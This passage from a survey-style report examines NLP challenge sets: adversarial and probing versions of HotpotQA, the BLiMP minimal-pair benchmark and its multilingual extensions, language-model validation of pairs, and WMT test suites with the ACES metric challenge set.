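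They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine random entities from the paragraphs as wrong options. A model that saw no paragraphs got 68.0% right, and one that saw them got 70.0%. Random entities are often of the wrong type, so this version was unusually easy to answer by shortcut, but it shows that a score can depend very little on the paragraphs.

### Adding distractor paragraphs

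The obvious fix is to find better distractors. Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar to each question and kept the eight that their model scored as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on distractors chosen the same way raised it to 60.1.

Retraining is easier to interpret here than it was for Adversarial SQuAD. This model can't combine paragraphs however long it trains, so most of the questions still didn't require two. Adding many more distractors didn't help enough either. The model still had an F1 of 53.1 with 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two needed ones.

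Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote a program, AddDoc, that makes up distractors instead of searching for them. One of their examples asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. One paragraph names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other puts its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so that word alone leads to the answer. AddDoc works as follows:

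1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer and replace the answer with a related word. Mumbai becomes Delhi.
2. Replace the paragraph's title with a random title from the development set. Tata Consultancy Services becomes "Valencia Street Circuit", so the copy no longer contradicts the real answer.
3. If the copy mentions the title of the other needed paragraph, replace that too.
4. Add another paragraph that contains the new title. Otherwise a model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else.
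5. Remove an old distractor for each new paragraph, so that the total stays at ten.

This edit preserves the label, and every model gets the same items. Jiang and Bansal made four versions of the development set. Each version has either four or eight fake paragraphs for each paragraph that contains the answer, placed either at random or at the start. Under the rules above, four fakes and their four partners fill all eight distractor places, so the versions with eight fakes must relax one of the rules.

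The table gives exact match scores with four fakes at random positions. "Supporting facts" means the model was also trained to mark the sentences that support the answer. The two-hop model adds a component that focuses on one part of the question at a time.

| Model | Ordinary | With fakes | With fakes, after training on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, supporting facts | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
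| Two-hop | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop, supporting facts | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

When the baseline changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from a fake paragraph 96% of the time. Jiang and Bansal read 50 of the modified items and found none in which a fake paragraph contradicted the real answer. With a sample that small, the true rate of contradictions could still be about 6%.

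Training on fakes worked better than training on AddSent distractors had. Moving the fakes to the start of the passage made almost no difference, and doubling their number lowered the models' scores by 1 to 4 points. But Jiang and Bansal did not vary the way the program makes the fakes. A retrained model may have learned to look for the link between the two needed paragraphs, or to discount paragraphs whose title doesn't fit the text, such as one about an IT company named after a racing circuit.

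AddDoc also leaves much of the dataset unchanged. It doesn't change comparison questions, and it can't repair a question like "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?", because one paragraph names the director, the debut and the producers. Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 bridge questions and found that 26 had the shortcut they were trying to remove. A score on their set therefore covers repaired questions, questions that never had the shortcut and questions that still have it.

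### Removing a needed paragraph

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, removed text instead of adding it. They define disconnected reasoning as finding each of two needed facts without using the other. Suppose a question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model may arrive at India by picking out any country with a date of independence, without identifying when the Cold War started.

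Their test, the DiRe probe, runs the model on each question twice more, each time without one of the two needed paragraphs. It keeps whichever of the two answers the model is more confident about. If m(q) is the model's ordinary score on question q and p(q) is the score of the answer kept by the probe, then the part of the total score that disconnected reasoning could explain is

$$\mathrm{DiRe} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \min\bigl(m(q),\, p(q)\bigr)$$

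For example, if the model has an F1 of 100 on a question when given all paragraphs and 67 in the probe, 67 points count as disconnected reasoning. The other 33 count as "multifact" reasoning, which uses the facts together.

XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, of which only 17.5 points counted as multifact. A much simpler model scored 60.2, with about the same number of multifact points. By this measure, nearly all of XLNet's improvement over the simpler model came from getting better at the shortcut. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, so it can't connect facts across paragraphs. As expected, its probe score was almost the same as its ordinary score.

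I think the probe shows less about models than the paper claims. It measures what a model can do when a paragraph is missing, but a model might guess in that case and still connect the paragraphs when it has both. The graduate students in Min and colleagues' study lost only 5 points without one of the paragraphs, so people would probably get a high DiRe score too. A 2021 study by Tang and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues describe in their survey, gives more direct evidence that models skip steps. Tang and colleagues tested models on the separate steps of bridge questions, and the models often got the full question right but one of its steps wrong.

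Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their probe. A model that already knows the missing fact can answer without the paragraph, and the probe counts this as disconnected reasoning even if the model connected the facts properly.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore also made a harder version of the dataset, in which each question appears three times. Two copies each lack one of the needed paragraphs, and the third lacks an irrelevant one, so that all three have the same length. The model must classify each copy as having enough information or not, and its answer earns credit only if all three classifications are correct. As with consistency on a contrast set, a model that always responds the same way scores zero. When they trained XLNet specifically to use disconnected reasoning, it reached an F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new version.

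The labels seem sound. Crowd workers checked 115 irrelevant paragraphs and found only two that could stand in for a needed one.

Trivedi and colleagues also compared their version with Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc data, using a stricter score that covers both the answer and the supporting sentences. Disconnected reasoning reached an F1 of 47 on AddDoc, 36 on the new version and 33 on a combination of the two. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a model gets no credit for a question in the new version if it misjudges any of the three copies, and AddDoc has no such rule. But the combination had the lowest score, so the two methods probably block partly different shortcuts.

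### Keeping the questions that one model missed

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, built their challenge set by filtering the 7,405 development questions, without adding or removing text. They ran a single-paragraph model on the questions and discarded every question on which the model's F1 was above zero, which left 1,653.

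The HotpotQA challenge set was made to test a training method that lowers a model's confidence when a passage contains the answer but not the evidence for it. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Input | All questions | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph baseline | One paragraph | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| Single-paragraph baseline | Two paragraphs | 62.0 | 30.1 |
| New method | One paragraph | 32.6 | 19.8 |
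| New method | Two paragraphs | 68.1 | 41.7 |
| New method | Selected sentences | 70.2 | 44.6 |

The baseline scores zero because the set contains only questions it got wrong, so its zero doesn't measure how good the new method is. Any model that makes different mistakes from the baseline will score above zero, even if it uses the same shortcut. In the third row, the new model was given one paragraph at a time and still had an F1 of 19.8 on questions that were supposed to need two, so some of them can be answered from a single paragraph.

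Selecting the questions a baseline gets wrong also selects questions with faulty labels. If 4% of the bridge questions in the development set have a wrong or ambiguous gold label, as in Min and colleagues' sample, about 234 questions are affected. If the baseline missed all of them, they would make up 14% of the challenge set.

### Why the scores don't compare

All three tests target the same weakness in the same dataset, but their results have almost nothing in common:

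| Test | Change to HotpotQA | Reported score | Sign of a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Bansal | Fake paragraphs replace distractors | Exact match | Higher score |
| Trivedi and colleagues, probe | One needed paragraph missing | Share of F1 due to disconnected reasoning | Lower share |
| Trivedi and colleagues, new version | Three copies of each question | F1, if all three judgments are right | Higher score |
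| Lee and colleagues | 78% of questions left out | F1 | Higher score |

Converting everything to F1 wouldn't solve this. Jiang and Bansal tested versions of HotpotQA's original baseline model, as did Trivedi and colleagues. The version with supporting facts kept 79% of its exact match score when Jiang and Bansal added fake paragraphs, which makes it look fairly robust. In Trivedi and colleagues' DiRe probe, only about 29% of the baseline's F1 counted as multifact reasoning, which makes it look as if it hardly connects facts. Both results can be true, because a model may resist a fake paragraph and still be able to guess the answer when a real one is missing.

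Lee and colleagues could have used either of the earlier tests, since both were public by then and they cite both papers, but they report results only on HotpotQA and their own subset. So readers can't tell whether their training method would have helped against fake paragraphs or lowered a model's DiRe score.

### Is the problem a lack of public sets?

Ho and colleagues first published their survey in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They name the lack of public challenge sets as one of two main concerns for work on reducing shortcuts in reading comprehension. Their evidence is a table of 13 studies that propose ways to do this, with the data each study used for testing:

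- Five used Adversarial SQuAD.
- Four used "custom" sets. These are Trivedi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, a 2022 study of whether models become more robust if they also learn to predict the evidence for an answer, and a 2023 study of intermediate reasoning steps.
- Four used something else, including Jiang and Bansal, who tested on their own sets.

Three of the survey's four authors wrote the 2023 study with another colleague, so people who were well aware of the problem still made a custom set.

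The table doesn't show whether a custom set is available, and the label "custom" covers very different cases. The set from Trivedi and colleagues is public and reusable because they released nearly everything. Their repository, StonyBrookNLP's *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, has the scripts that generate the probe and the new version, a separate scoring script for each, and sample predictions from XLNet. It also has the finished datasets to download, because the scripts may produce different items on another machine even with the same seed.

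Lee and colleagues' paper links to neither code nor a list of the 1,653 questions. HotpotQA's website still offers the development questions, so someone could train a similar baseline and repeat the filtering. But a baseline trained with another seed would miss different questions and so produce a different set. The size of the original set is also uncertain. The paper gives the 1,653 questions as 21.5% of the development set, but that set has 7,405 questions, which would make them 22.3%. Without the list, nobody can tell which number is wrong.

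Jiang and Bansal released their code and data, and other teams used them. Besides Trivedi and colleagues, *Ask to Understand* (2022) used the set to test a model that generates a question for each reasoning step, along with an older model, DFGN, whose score dropped considerably. Hugging Face also hosts a copy of *Adversarial-MultiHopQA*, generated with the original code and uploaded by sagnikrayc as *adversarial_hotpotqa*. It has one validation file, whereas Jiang and Bansal had four versions of the development set, so anyone comparing scores first has to work out which version the file is.

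Another public set is missing from the survey's table. *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019) identified which of the two required paragraphs comes first in the reasoning, and the team released the data so that later results would be comparable.

At least three teams have released public challenge sets for HotpotQA, so the claim that such sets are lacking is too strong. But most teams don't use the same set, which is the other part of Ho and colleagues' complaint.

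### Later datasets and current models

The group that built the DiRe probe then made a new dataset, MuSiQue (2022), instead of repairing HotpotQA again. MuSiQue joins single-step questions into longer ones and selects them so that disconnected reasoning is less useful. A model that can't combine paragraphs scores about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets. One version adds questions whose paragraphs don't contain enough information, like the incomplete copies in the group's version of HotpotQA. MuSiQue is public and has its own training data, so it can replace HotpotQA as a standard test set, but it doesn't show how models tested only on HotpotQA would have done.

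The models in these experiments all date from 2021 or earlier, except the one compared with DFGN in *Ask to Understand*. No leading model of 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on any of the three HotpotQA tests. The closest result is still from the 2024 test that gave GPT-4 misleading paragraphs.

It would be hard to judge a current model with the DiRe probe, because the model was probably trained on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA and may have memorized the missing fact. Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs have a similar problem, since a model that has memorized where Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters can ignore Delhi without connecting any paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues' three-copy version would be a better choice, because a model that has memorized the answer still has to detect that a paragraph is missing.

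## BLiMP: generated sentence pairs reused across languages

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is still in regular use in 2026, and other teams have extended its design to more than 100 languages. By contrast, few teams besides their makers have used the HotpotQA challenge sets.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests which rules of English grammar a language model has learned. Each item is a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. An example is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model gets a point when it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

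### How the pairs are made

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set tests one contrast. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program fills them from a word list, as with HANS. The list has over 3,000 entries, each marked with grammatical features such as whether a verb takes an object, so the program can build a suitable sentence around any verb it picks.

The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one of them. This keeps out other differences but limits what the set can cover. For instance, BLiMP has only a few special cases of ellipsis, because leaving words out normally makes a sentence shorter.

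*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for their low structural diversity and implausible sentences. Warstadt and colleagues give "Sam ran around some glaciers" as an example of an implausible sentence, but point out that both sentences in such a pair are equally odd, so the oddness shouldn't affect which one is more probable. Low diversity is still a problem because a model may get most pairs from one template right or wrong together, as happened with HANS.

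### Scoring by sentence probability

A language model reads a sentence from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The probability of the sentence is the product of these numbers. Here is the calculation for the cats, with invented probabilities:

| Sentence | "The cats" | Verb | "Tim" | Full stop | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim. | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
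| The cats annoys Tim. | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 10⁻¹² |

The first sentence is almost seven times as probable, so the model scores a point. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking and avoids very small numbers. A model that guesses at random scores 50% on average.

The words after the verb also affect the sentence's probability. In the table, "Tim" is three times as likely after "annoys" as after "annoy". If it were 30 times as likely, the model would lose the point even though it preferred the correct verb. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also compared only the probabilities of the critical word. The overall results were similar, though they differed on some sets, and only the full-sentence method works on all 67.

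The comparison has to stay within a pair because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, words and meaning. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) studied 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they aren't paired.

### What people and the first models scored

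Warstadt and colleagues had 20 crowd workers judge five pairs from each set, about 0.5% of the items. The majority agreed with the gold label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed 88.6% of the time. A set stayed in BLiMP only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and two sets failed.

GPT-2 was the most accurate of the four original models, at 81.5%. The table compares its accuracy with that of individual people on six of the 12 groups of phenomena.

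| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
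| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Limits on question formation | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |

A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, so local word patterns solve little of the set. All of these models date from 2019 or earlier.

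Comparing results across sets can reveal a shortcut. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable, but replacing "what" with "that" makes it unacceptable because "find" then lacks an object. In other sets, the verb has an object and "that" is correct. The models mostly succeeded when "that" was correct and failed when "what" was. A model that assigns "that" a higher probability in both cases would produce this pattern without knowing the rule. Warstadt and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single set.

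### Why other teams could use it

The project's repository, alexwarstadt's *BLiMP*, contains all 67,000 sentence pairs, the models' outputs and every human judgment, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. Warstadt and colleagues also released the generator. In 2021 they found that the journal version had misreported some results, and they posted the corrected figures in the repository.

The test requires no fine-tuning, so teams don't have to choose training data or average over seeds. The result is a single percentage, and nobody has to interpret generated answers. The test also takes little compute. In *TatBLiMP*, Saetov and Gaynullin (2026) scored a small model on 1,248 pairs in 37 seconds on one graphics processor.

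The BabyLM challenge, a competition that started in 2023, uses BLiMP to evaluate models trained on about as many words as a child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the best models they reviewed reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The challenge uses the individual human score of 88.6% as its baseline. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority score of about 96% might be more accurate, which would put the models much further behind.

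The generator allows experiments that the fixed items don't. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) sorted existing pairs from BLiMP and two other collections by how common their words are. A larger GPT-2 got 89% of relative-clause pairs right when the words were common and 41% when they were rare. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) instead generated new pairs for all 67 sets, using common, rare and very rare words. Seven open models scored only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. The two studies used different models and different methods. Sorted pairs may differ in more than word frequency, while *FreqBLiMP* kept the same contrasts at every frequency level.

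The strongest of those seven models, Gemma 4 31B, scored 78.6% on the pairs with common words. That is below GPT-2's 81.5% on the original items, but the new pairs use different vocabulary, so the two scores don't show a decline.

A model's score can depend on whether and how sentence probabilities are adjusted for length. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests that includes BLiMP, divides each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens. This can reverse the result when one sentence in a pair has more tokens than the other. On the Tatar pairs, Saetov and Gaynullin found that dividing by length in bytes lowered the score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 81% to 71%.

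### Versions in other languages

The simplest way to make a new version is to translate the old one. The first Chinese set, CLiMP, has a translated BLiMP vocabulary with some Chinese additions, as *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes. Later teams mostly started from real sentences or wrote their own:

- *RuBLiMP* (2024) edits sentences from Russian texts by rule and removes items that may have been in models' training data.
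- Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, changed word endings in treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotation.
- *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) consists of pairs that three fluent speakers wrote by hand.
- Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, took examples of correct and incorrect usage from a Quebec government website.
- Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, wrote 493 Romanian pairs and had Claude Opus 5.5 write thousands more.

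| Language | Pairs | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| English | 67,000 | 20 judges for five pairs per set |
| Russian | 45,000 | Students checked whether pairs isolate the contrast |
| 101 languages | 128,321 | Spot checks |
| Irish | 1,020 | At least two fluent speakers per pair |
| Quebec French | 1,761 | 12 judges per pair |
| Tatar | 1,248 | A native speaker approved every pair |
| Romanian, handwritten | 493 | At least 50 judges per pair |
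| Romanian, model-written | 5,942 | Two or three annotators per pair |

The set with the most languages has the narrowest coverage, because it tests only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. In Turkish, even a plural subject can take a singular verb, so making the verb singular wouldn't make the sentence wrong. Jumelet and colleagues checked how often subjects and verbs agree in each language's treebank. When a plural subject came before the verb, the verb was plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish, so the researchers dropped the Turkish case.

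Automatic editing produces more errors when the rules are subtler. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) made 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages to test words like "ever" and "anymore", which usually need a negation. Reviewers flagged a pair in 9.6% of their judgments overall and in 30% of those on English. The error rate across all the pairs is probably lower, because a third of each reviewed sample was normally made up of the pairs on which models most strongly preferred the wrong sentence. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the flagged pairs.

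A borrowed list of phenomena can also omit important features of a language. The Tatar set took most of its list from a Turkish version, which derives from the English one. It leaves out vowel harmony, the matching of vowels within a word, although Saetov and Gaynullin say native speakers notice violations of it first. Their rules require every changed form to be a real word, and breaking vowel harmony produces a non-word.

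The Romanian results suggest model-written pairs are easier, as Gill and colleagues found for contrast sets. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, got 82% of the handwritten pairs right and 91% of the model-written ones. All four of the large pretrained models that Popa and colleagues tested did better on the model-written pairs, while small models they trained themselves mostly did about the same on both sets or slightly worse on the model-written one. Both sets cover the same 50 phenomena and had been checked by people.

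### Models that hide their probabilities

Many commercial models don't expose the token probabilities that the score requires. Beauchemin and colleagues tested 77 open models and left out private ones for this reason. White and Arase tried asking the model whether each sentence is acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "Yes". This method uses fewer token probabilities, but the model must still expose them.

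The remaining option is to show the model both sentences and ask it to choose. Jumelet and colleagues note that researchers disagree about this method. A 2023 study found that GPT-3 was poor at such judgments, a 2024 study suggested that comparing probabilities may work better, and a 2025 study found that asking works better for larger models.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three commercial models this question: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. At least two of the three chose the intended sentence in 98.3% of 348 English pairs. BLiMP is nearly saturated by this method, although the figure isn't comparable with scores based on probabilities. A perfect score would not be desirable, because at most half of the human judges had chosen the intended sentence in 5.5% of those pairs.

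### Can language models check the labels?

In this November 2026 study, Tang and Qu mainly asked whether language models can replace the people who check a new set. They used every individual judgment on the 348 English pairs, with about 20 judges per pair, and on 1,693 Quebec French pairs, with 12 judges per pair. They call a pair unsupported if at most half of its judges chose the intended sentence, and they found 19 such pairs in English and 112 in French. An unsupported pair isn't necessarily wrong, since people may speak different dialects.

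Each model checked the pairs in two ways. In forced choice, it picked the better sentence and rejected the pair if its pick wasn't the intended one. In rating, it scored each sentence separately on a scale of 1 to 5 and rejected the pair if the intended sentence didn't score higher. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three and five human judges, using the remaining judges as the reference. The table gives percentages.

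| Validator | English: unsupported pairs caught | English: agreement with majority | French: unsupported pairs caught | French: agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 47 | 87 | 50 | 86 |
| Three judges | 46 | 92 | 50 | 91 |
| Five judges | 44 | 93 | 49 | 93 |
| Models, forced choice | 9–20 | 94–95 | 38–46 | 90–91 |
| Models, rating | 38–52 | 81–90 | 68–75 | 74–79 |

In the English forced-choice task, the models agreed with the majority more often than five people did but missed most of the unsupported pairs. Because most labels are right, even a validator that accepted every English label would agree with the majority about 95% of the time without catching any unsupported pairs.

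The comparison with one judge needs some care because a single judge catches about half of the unsupported pairs almost by definition, and also rejects many good ones. There were only 19 unsupported English pairs, so the range from 9% to 20% is about two to four pairs. On a measure that combines pairs caught with false alarms, the best model scored between one judge and three, but the data couldn't rule out that it equalled three.

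### What filtering does to the scores

The second part of the study has firmer results. Tang and Qu scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, by sentence probability. They used Gemini's ratings as their main filter because those had done best on English. Among the pairs that people supported, the models were 18.9 points less accurate on those the filter rejected than on those it accepted. The gap appeared for all ten models and for every validator.

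In one French pair, the intended sentence uses "copinages" and the other uses the English loanword "plugs". Eleven of the twelve judges chose "copinages", but six of the seven validators (three models, each used in two ways, plus their majority vote) rejected the pair. Only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence.

Some of the gap reflects ordinary difficulty, since pairs that a single human judge rejected were also 13.7 points harder for the models. The main filter's gap was clearly larger than that but similar to the gap for three judges. In forced choice, the validators rejected about as many good pairs as three judges did, but the pairs they rejected were 6 to 10 points harder than the ones the judges rejected. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share preferences because they are trained on similar text, but didn't test this explanation.

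Deleting all the sentence pairs the filter rejected raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random sentence pairs did not change it. On the French set filtered this way, the models scored 3.4 points higher on average than on a version filtered by people. Their ranking barely changed, as at most two of the 45 pairs of models changed order. A set filtered this way can still show which model is better, but it makes the models look closer to mastering the grammar than they are.

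Tang and Qu then repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, with the models, filter and criteria fixed in advance. Good pairs that the filter rejected were 13.4 points harder, and deleting all rejected pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. The Dutch evidence is weaker because the filter's gap was not clearly larger than the gap for one human rater, and because the average score was the same whether people or the model did the filtering.

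### Where cheap checking works

Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. In French, the main filter rejected 426 of the 1,693 pairs, including 85 of the 112 unsupported ones. Judges who checked only those 426 would do about a quarter of the work and see about three quarters of the unsupported pairs, and the 341 good pairs among them would stay in the set. In English, the same filter rejected 31 pairs, including only 8 of the 19 unsupported ones, so people would still need to check a sample of the pairs it accepted.

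Sets built from templates take less work to check by hand. Warstadt and colleagues paid crowd workers 25 cents for five judgments, so the 6,700 judgments behind BLiMP cost about $335. Checking five pairs from a template can reveal that it is faulty, but won't catch every faulty pair it produces. The Quebec French pairs were not built from templates, so each one had to be checked, and the twelve judges spent up to 20 hours each.

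Released files can also contain mistakes even after the labels have been checked. Tang and Qu found that the acceptable and unacceptable sentences were swapped in the Quebec French release, and that 18 pairs contained the same sentence twice. A team that used those files without noticing the swap would give models credit for choosing the unacceptable sentence.

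## ACES and the WMT test suites: challenge sets run every year

Teams that make challenge sets for reading comprehension usually have to run the models themselves. In machine translation, developers run their own systems on challenge sets once a year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). WMT centres on shared tasks, competitions in which all participants run their systems on the same new data.

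Outside teams can add two kinds of challenge sets to that data. Test suites, part of WMT since 2018, check translation systems, while metric challenge sets check metrics, the programs that score translations automatically.

### Test suites for translation systems

Any team can submit a test suite. WMT (2026) gave these steps for the latest round:

1. By 4 June, the team sends in texts to translate, up to a million tokens in total. It can add reference translations and a prompt for each text.
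2. On 18 June, the organisers mix these texts into the standard test set and send everything to the developers of translation systems.
3. By 2 July, the developers translate it all and return the output.
4. On 16 July, the organisers send each team the translations of its own texts from every participating system.
5. The team scores the translations, writes a paper for the October proceedings and supplies a short summary for the organisers' overview.

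The team can test many systems without access to any of them. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them submitted by participants.

The organisers make the source texts public, but each team chooses its own scoring method, which may involve human judges. Someone who builds a new system the following year can translate the same texts, but can get a comparable score only if the team released a scoring program or is willing to judge again. Test suites are therefore public but not always reusable. WMT's *Subtask*, a description of the scheme, calls it an "unshared task" because every participant does something different.

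Test suites can provide information that the main evaluation doesn't. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that human evaluators at WMT 2026 marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems. They graded each error as minor or major, but the released data don't include error types.

*TACTICS* (2026) criticises WMT for leaving specific phenomena to separately contributed challenge sets. The paper describes the standard test set as drawn from a chosen domain, "usually online news", so that it includes a difficult phenomenon only by chance. This description relies on a 2020 paper and is partly out of date. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the organisers also used stories, speech and social media, and selected the harder texts with a program. But a set of hard texts can still miss a particular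 phenomenon, so the main criticism holds.

### Challenge sets for metrics

A reference-based metric compares a translation with one written by a person. BLEU, the oldest in common use, counts the word sequences the two translations share. Many newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Reference-free metrics compare the translation only with the source text.

The WMT organisers introduced challenge sets for metrics in 2021 and opened the task to other teams in 2022. In the first round, teams called Breakers submit items they expect metrics to get wrong. In the second, metric developers, called Builders, score those items. In the third, the Breakers receive all the scores and analyse them.

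The schedule can be tight. In 2026, the Breakers were due to get their scores on 3 August, four days before the paper deadline (WMT, 2026).

### How an ACES item works

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, contributed the largest set of the 2022 round. ACES stands for Translation Accuracy Challenge Set. Each item has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one:

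| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Source (German) | Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin. |
| Reference | The manager fired the baker. |
| Good translation | The manager fired the female baker. |
| Incorrect translation | The manager fired the male baker. |

The German word "Bäckerin" means a female baker. The English reference does not give the baker's gender, so a metric can identify the better translation only from the source.

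The metric scores both translations and gets the item right if the good one scores higher. A tie counts as wrong. Amrhein and colleagues report the result as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

A metric that gets 80 of 100 items right has a τ of 0.6, and one that guesses has a τ of about 0. Adding 1 to τ and halving the result gives the share of items the metric gets right.

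### Building 36,476 items from older datasets

ACES has 36,476 items in 146 language pairs and covers 68 phenomena, which Amrhein and colleagues sorted into ten categories. They capped each phenomenon at 1,000 items to limit the work of scoring. They wrote some of the items by hand, but made most of them from datasets that already existed:

- FLORES, a set of Wikipedia sentences with professional translations into at least 101 languages, supplied material for errors such as wrong dates. In one item, "November" becomes "Nov." in the good translation and "August" in the incorrect one.
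- PAWS-X contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings. One sentence became the reference and the other the incorrect translation.
- XNLI is a multilingual NLI dataset. With the premise "Real noise appeals to the old" as the reference, the incorrect translation is the hypothesis "Real noise appeals to the young and appalls the old".
- WinoMT, a test of gender bias in translation, supplied the sentence about the baker. Amrhein and colleagues cut the clause that revealed the baker's gender in English.
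- A WMT test suite from 2018 supplied 200 examples of the pronouns "it" and "they", along with translations that people had already judged.

The last of these shows that a public record makes reuse possible, since a test suite for translation systems became part of a test for metrics four years later.

Building on older data also carries over its errors, and generating examples by program adds new ones. To create translations that are too specific or too general, a program replaced a noun with a narrower or broader term from a dictionary database, always using the first sense listed. One published example changes "Ted is John's son" to "Ted is John 's male offspring", which is clumsy but not wrong.

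DEMETR, a 2022 alternative to ACES, is smaller and covers only translations into English, but people checked every item. In a follow-up paper, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) name this manual checking as DEMETR's advantage over ACES.

### The overall score

The ACES-Score is a weighted sum of the average τ in each category:

| Weight | Categories |
|---|---|
| 5 | Addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation (too specific), undertranslation (too general) |
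| 1 | Untranslated text, text that should have stayed untranslated, real-world knowledge, wrong language |
| 0.1 | Punctuation |

Scores can range from −29.1 to 29.1. The weights come from a scheme for human evaluation, in which a major error counts five times as much as a minor one. Amrhein and colleagues treated untranslated text as minor because it is easy to spot, and errors in real-world knowledge as minor because they didn't expect metrics to have any.

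In 2022, 24 metrics scored the whole set, and their average was 10.8. KG-BERTScore came first with 17.3, ahead of COMETKiwi with 16.8. Both are reference-free metrics. BLEU came last with −3.1.

That order depends on the weights. KG-BERTScore was far better at detecting added text, with a τ of 0.79 against COMETKiwi's 0.36. If addition had a weight of 1 instead of 5, COMETKiwi would lead by 15.4 to 14.1. Addition also counts as much as mistranslation, although it has only 999 items to mistranslation's 24,457. Amrhein and colleagues warn against ranking metrics by this score alone and recommend using it to spot changes in a metric before looking at the individual categories.

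### Metrics that ignored the source

The gender items come in two versions, one with a feminine source and one with a masculine source. Like a contrast set, they expose a metric that ignores the part that changes. The table gives the percentage of items that five metrics got right for each version, for jobs that people stereotypically associate with men. A metric that ignores the gender in the source scores the same English sentence higher both times, so its two percentages add up to about 100.

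| Metric | Compares the translation with | Source says a woman | Source says a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference | 19.3 | 80.9 |
| UniTE | Source and reference | 5.5 | 96.7 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 97.0 | 68.7 |
| UniTE-src | Source | 98.8 | 86.8 |
| COMETKiwi | Source | 98.2 | 96.9 |

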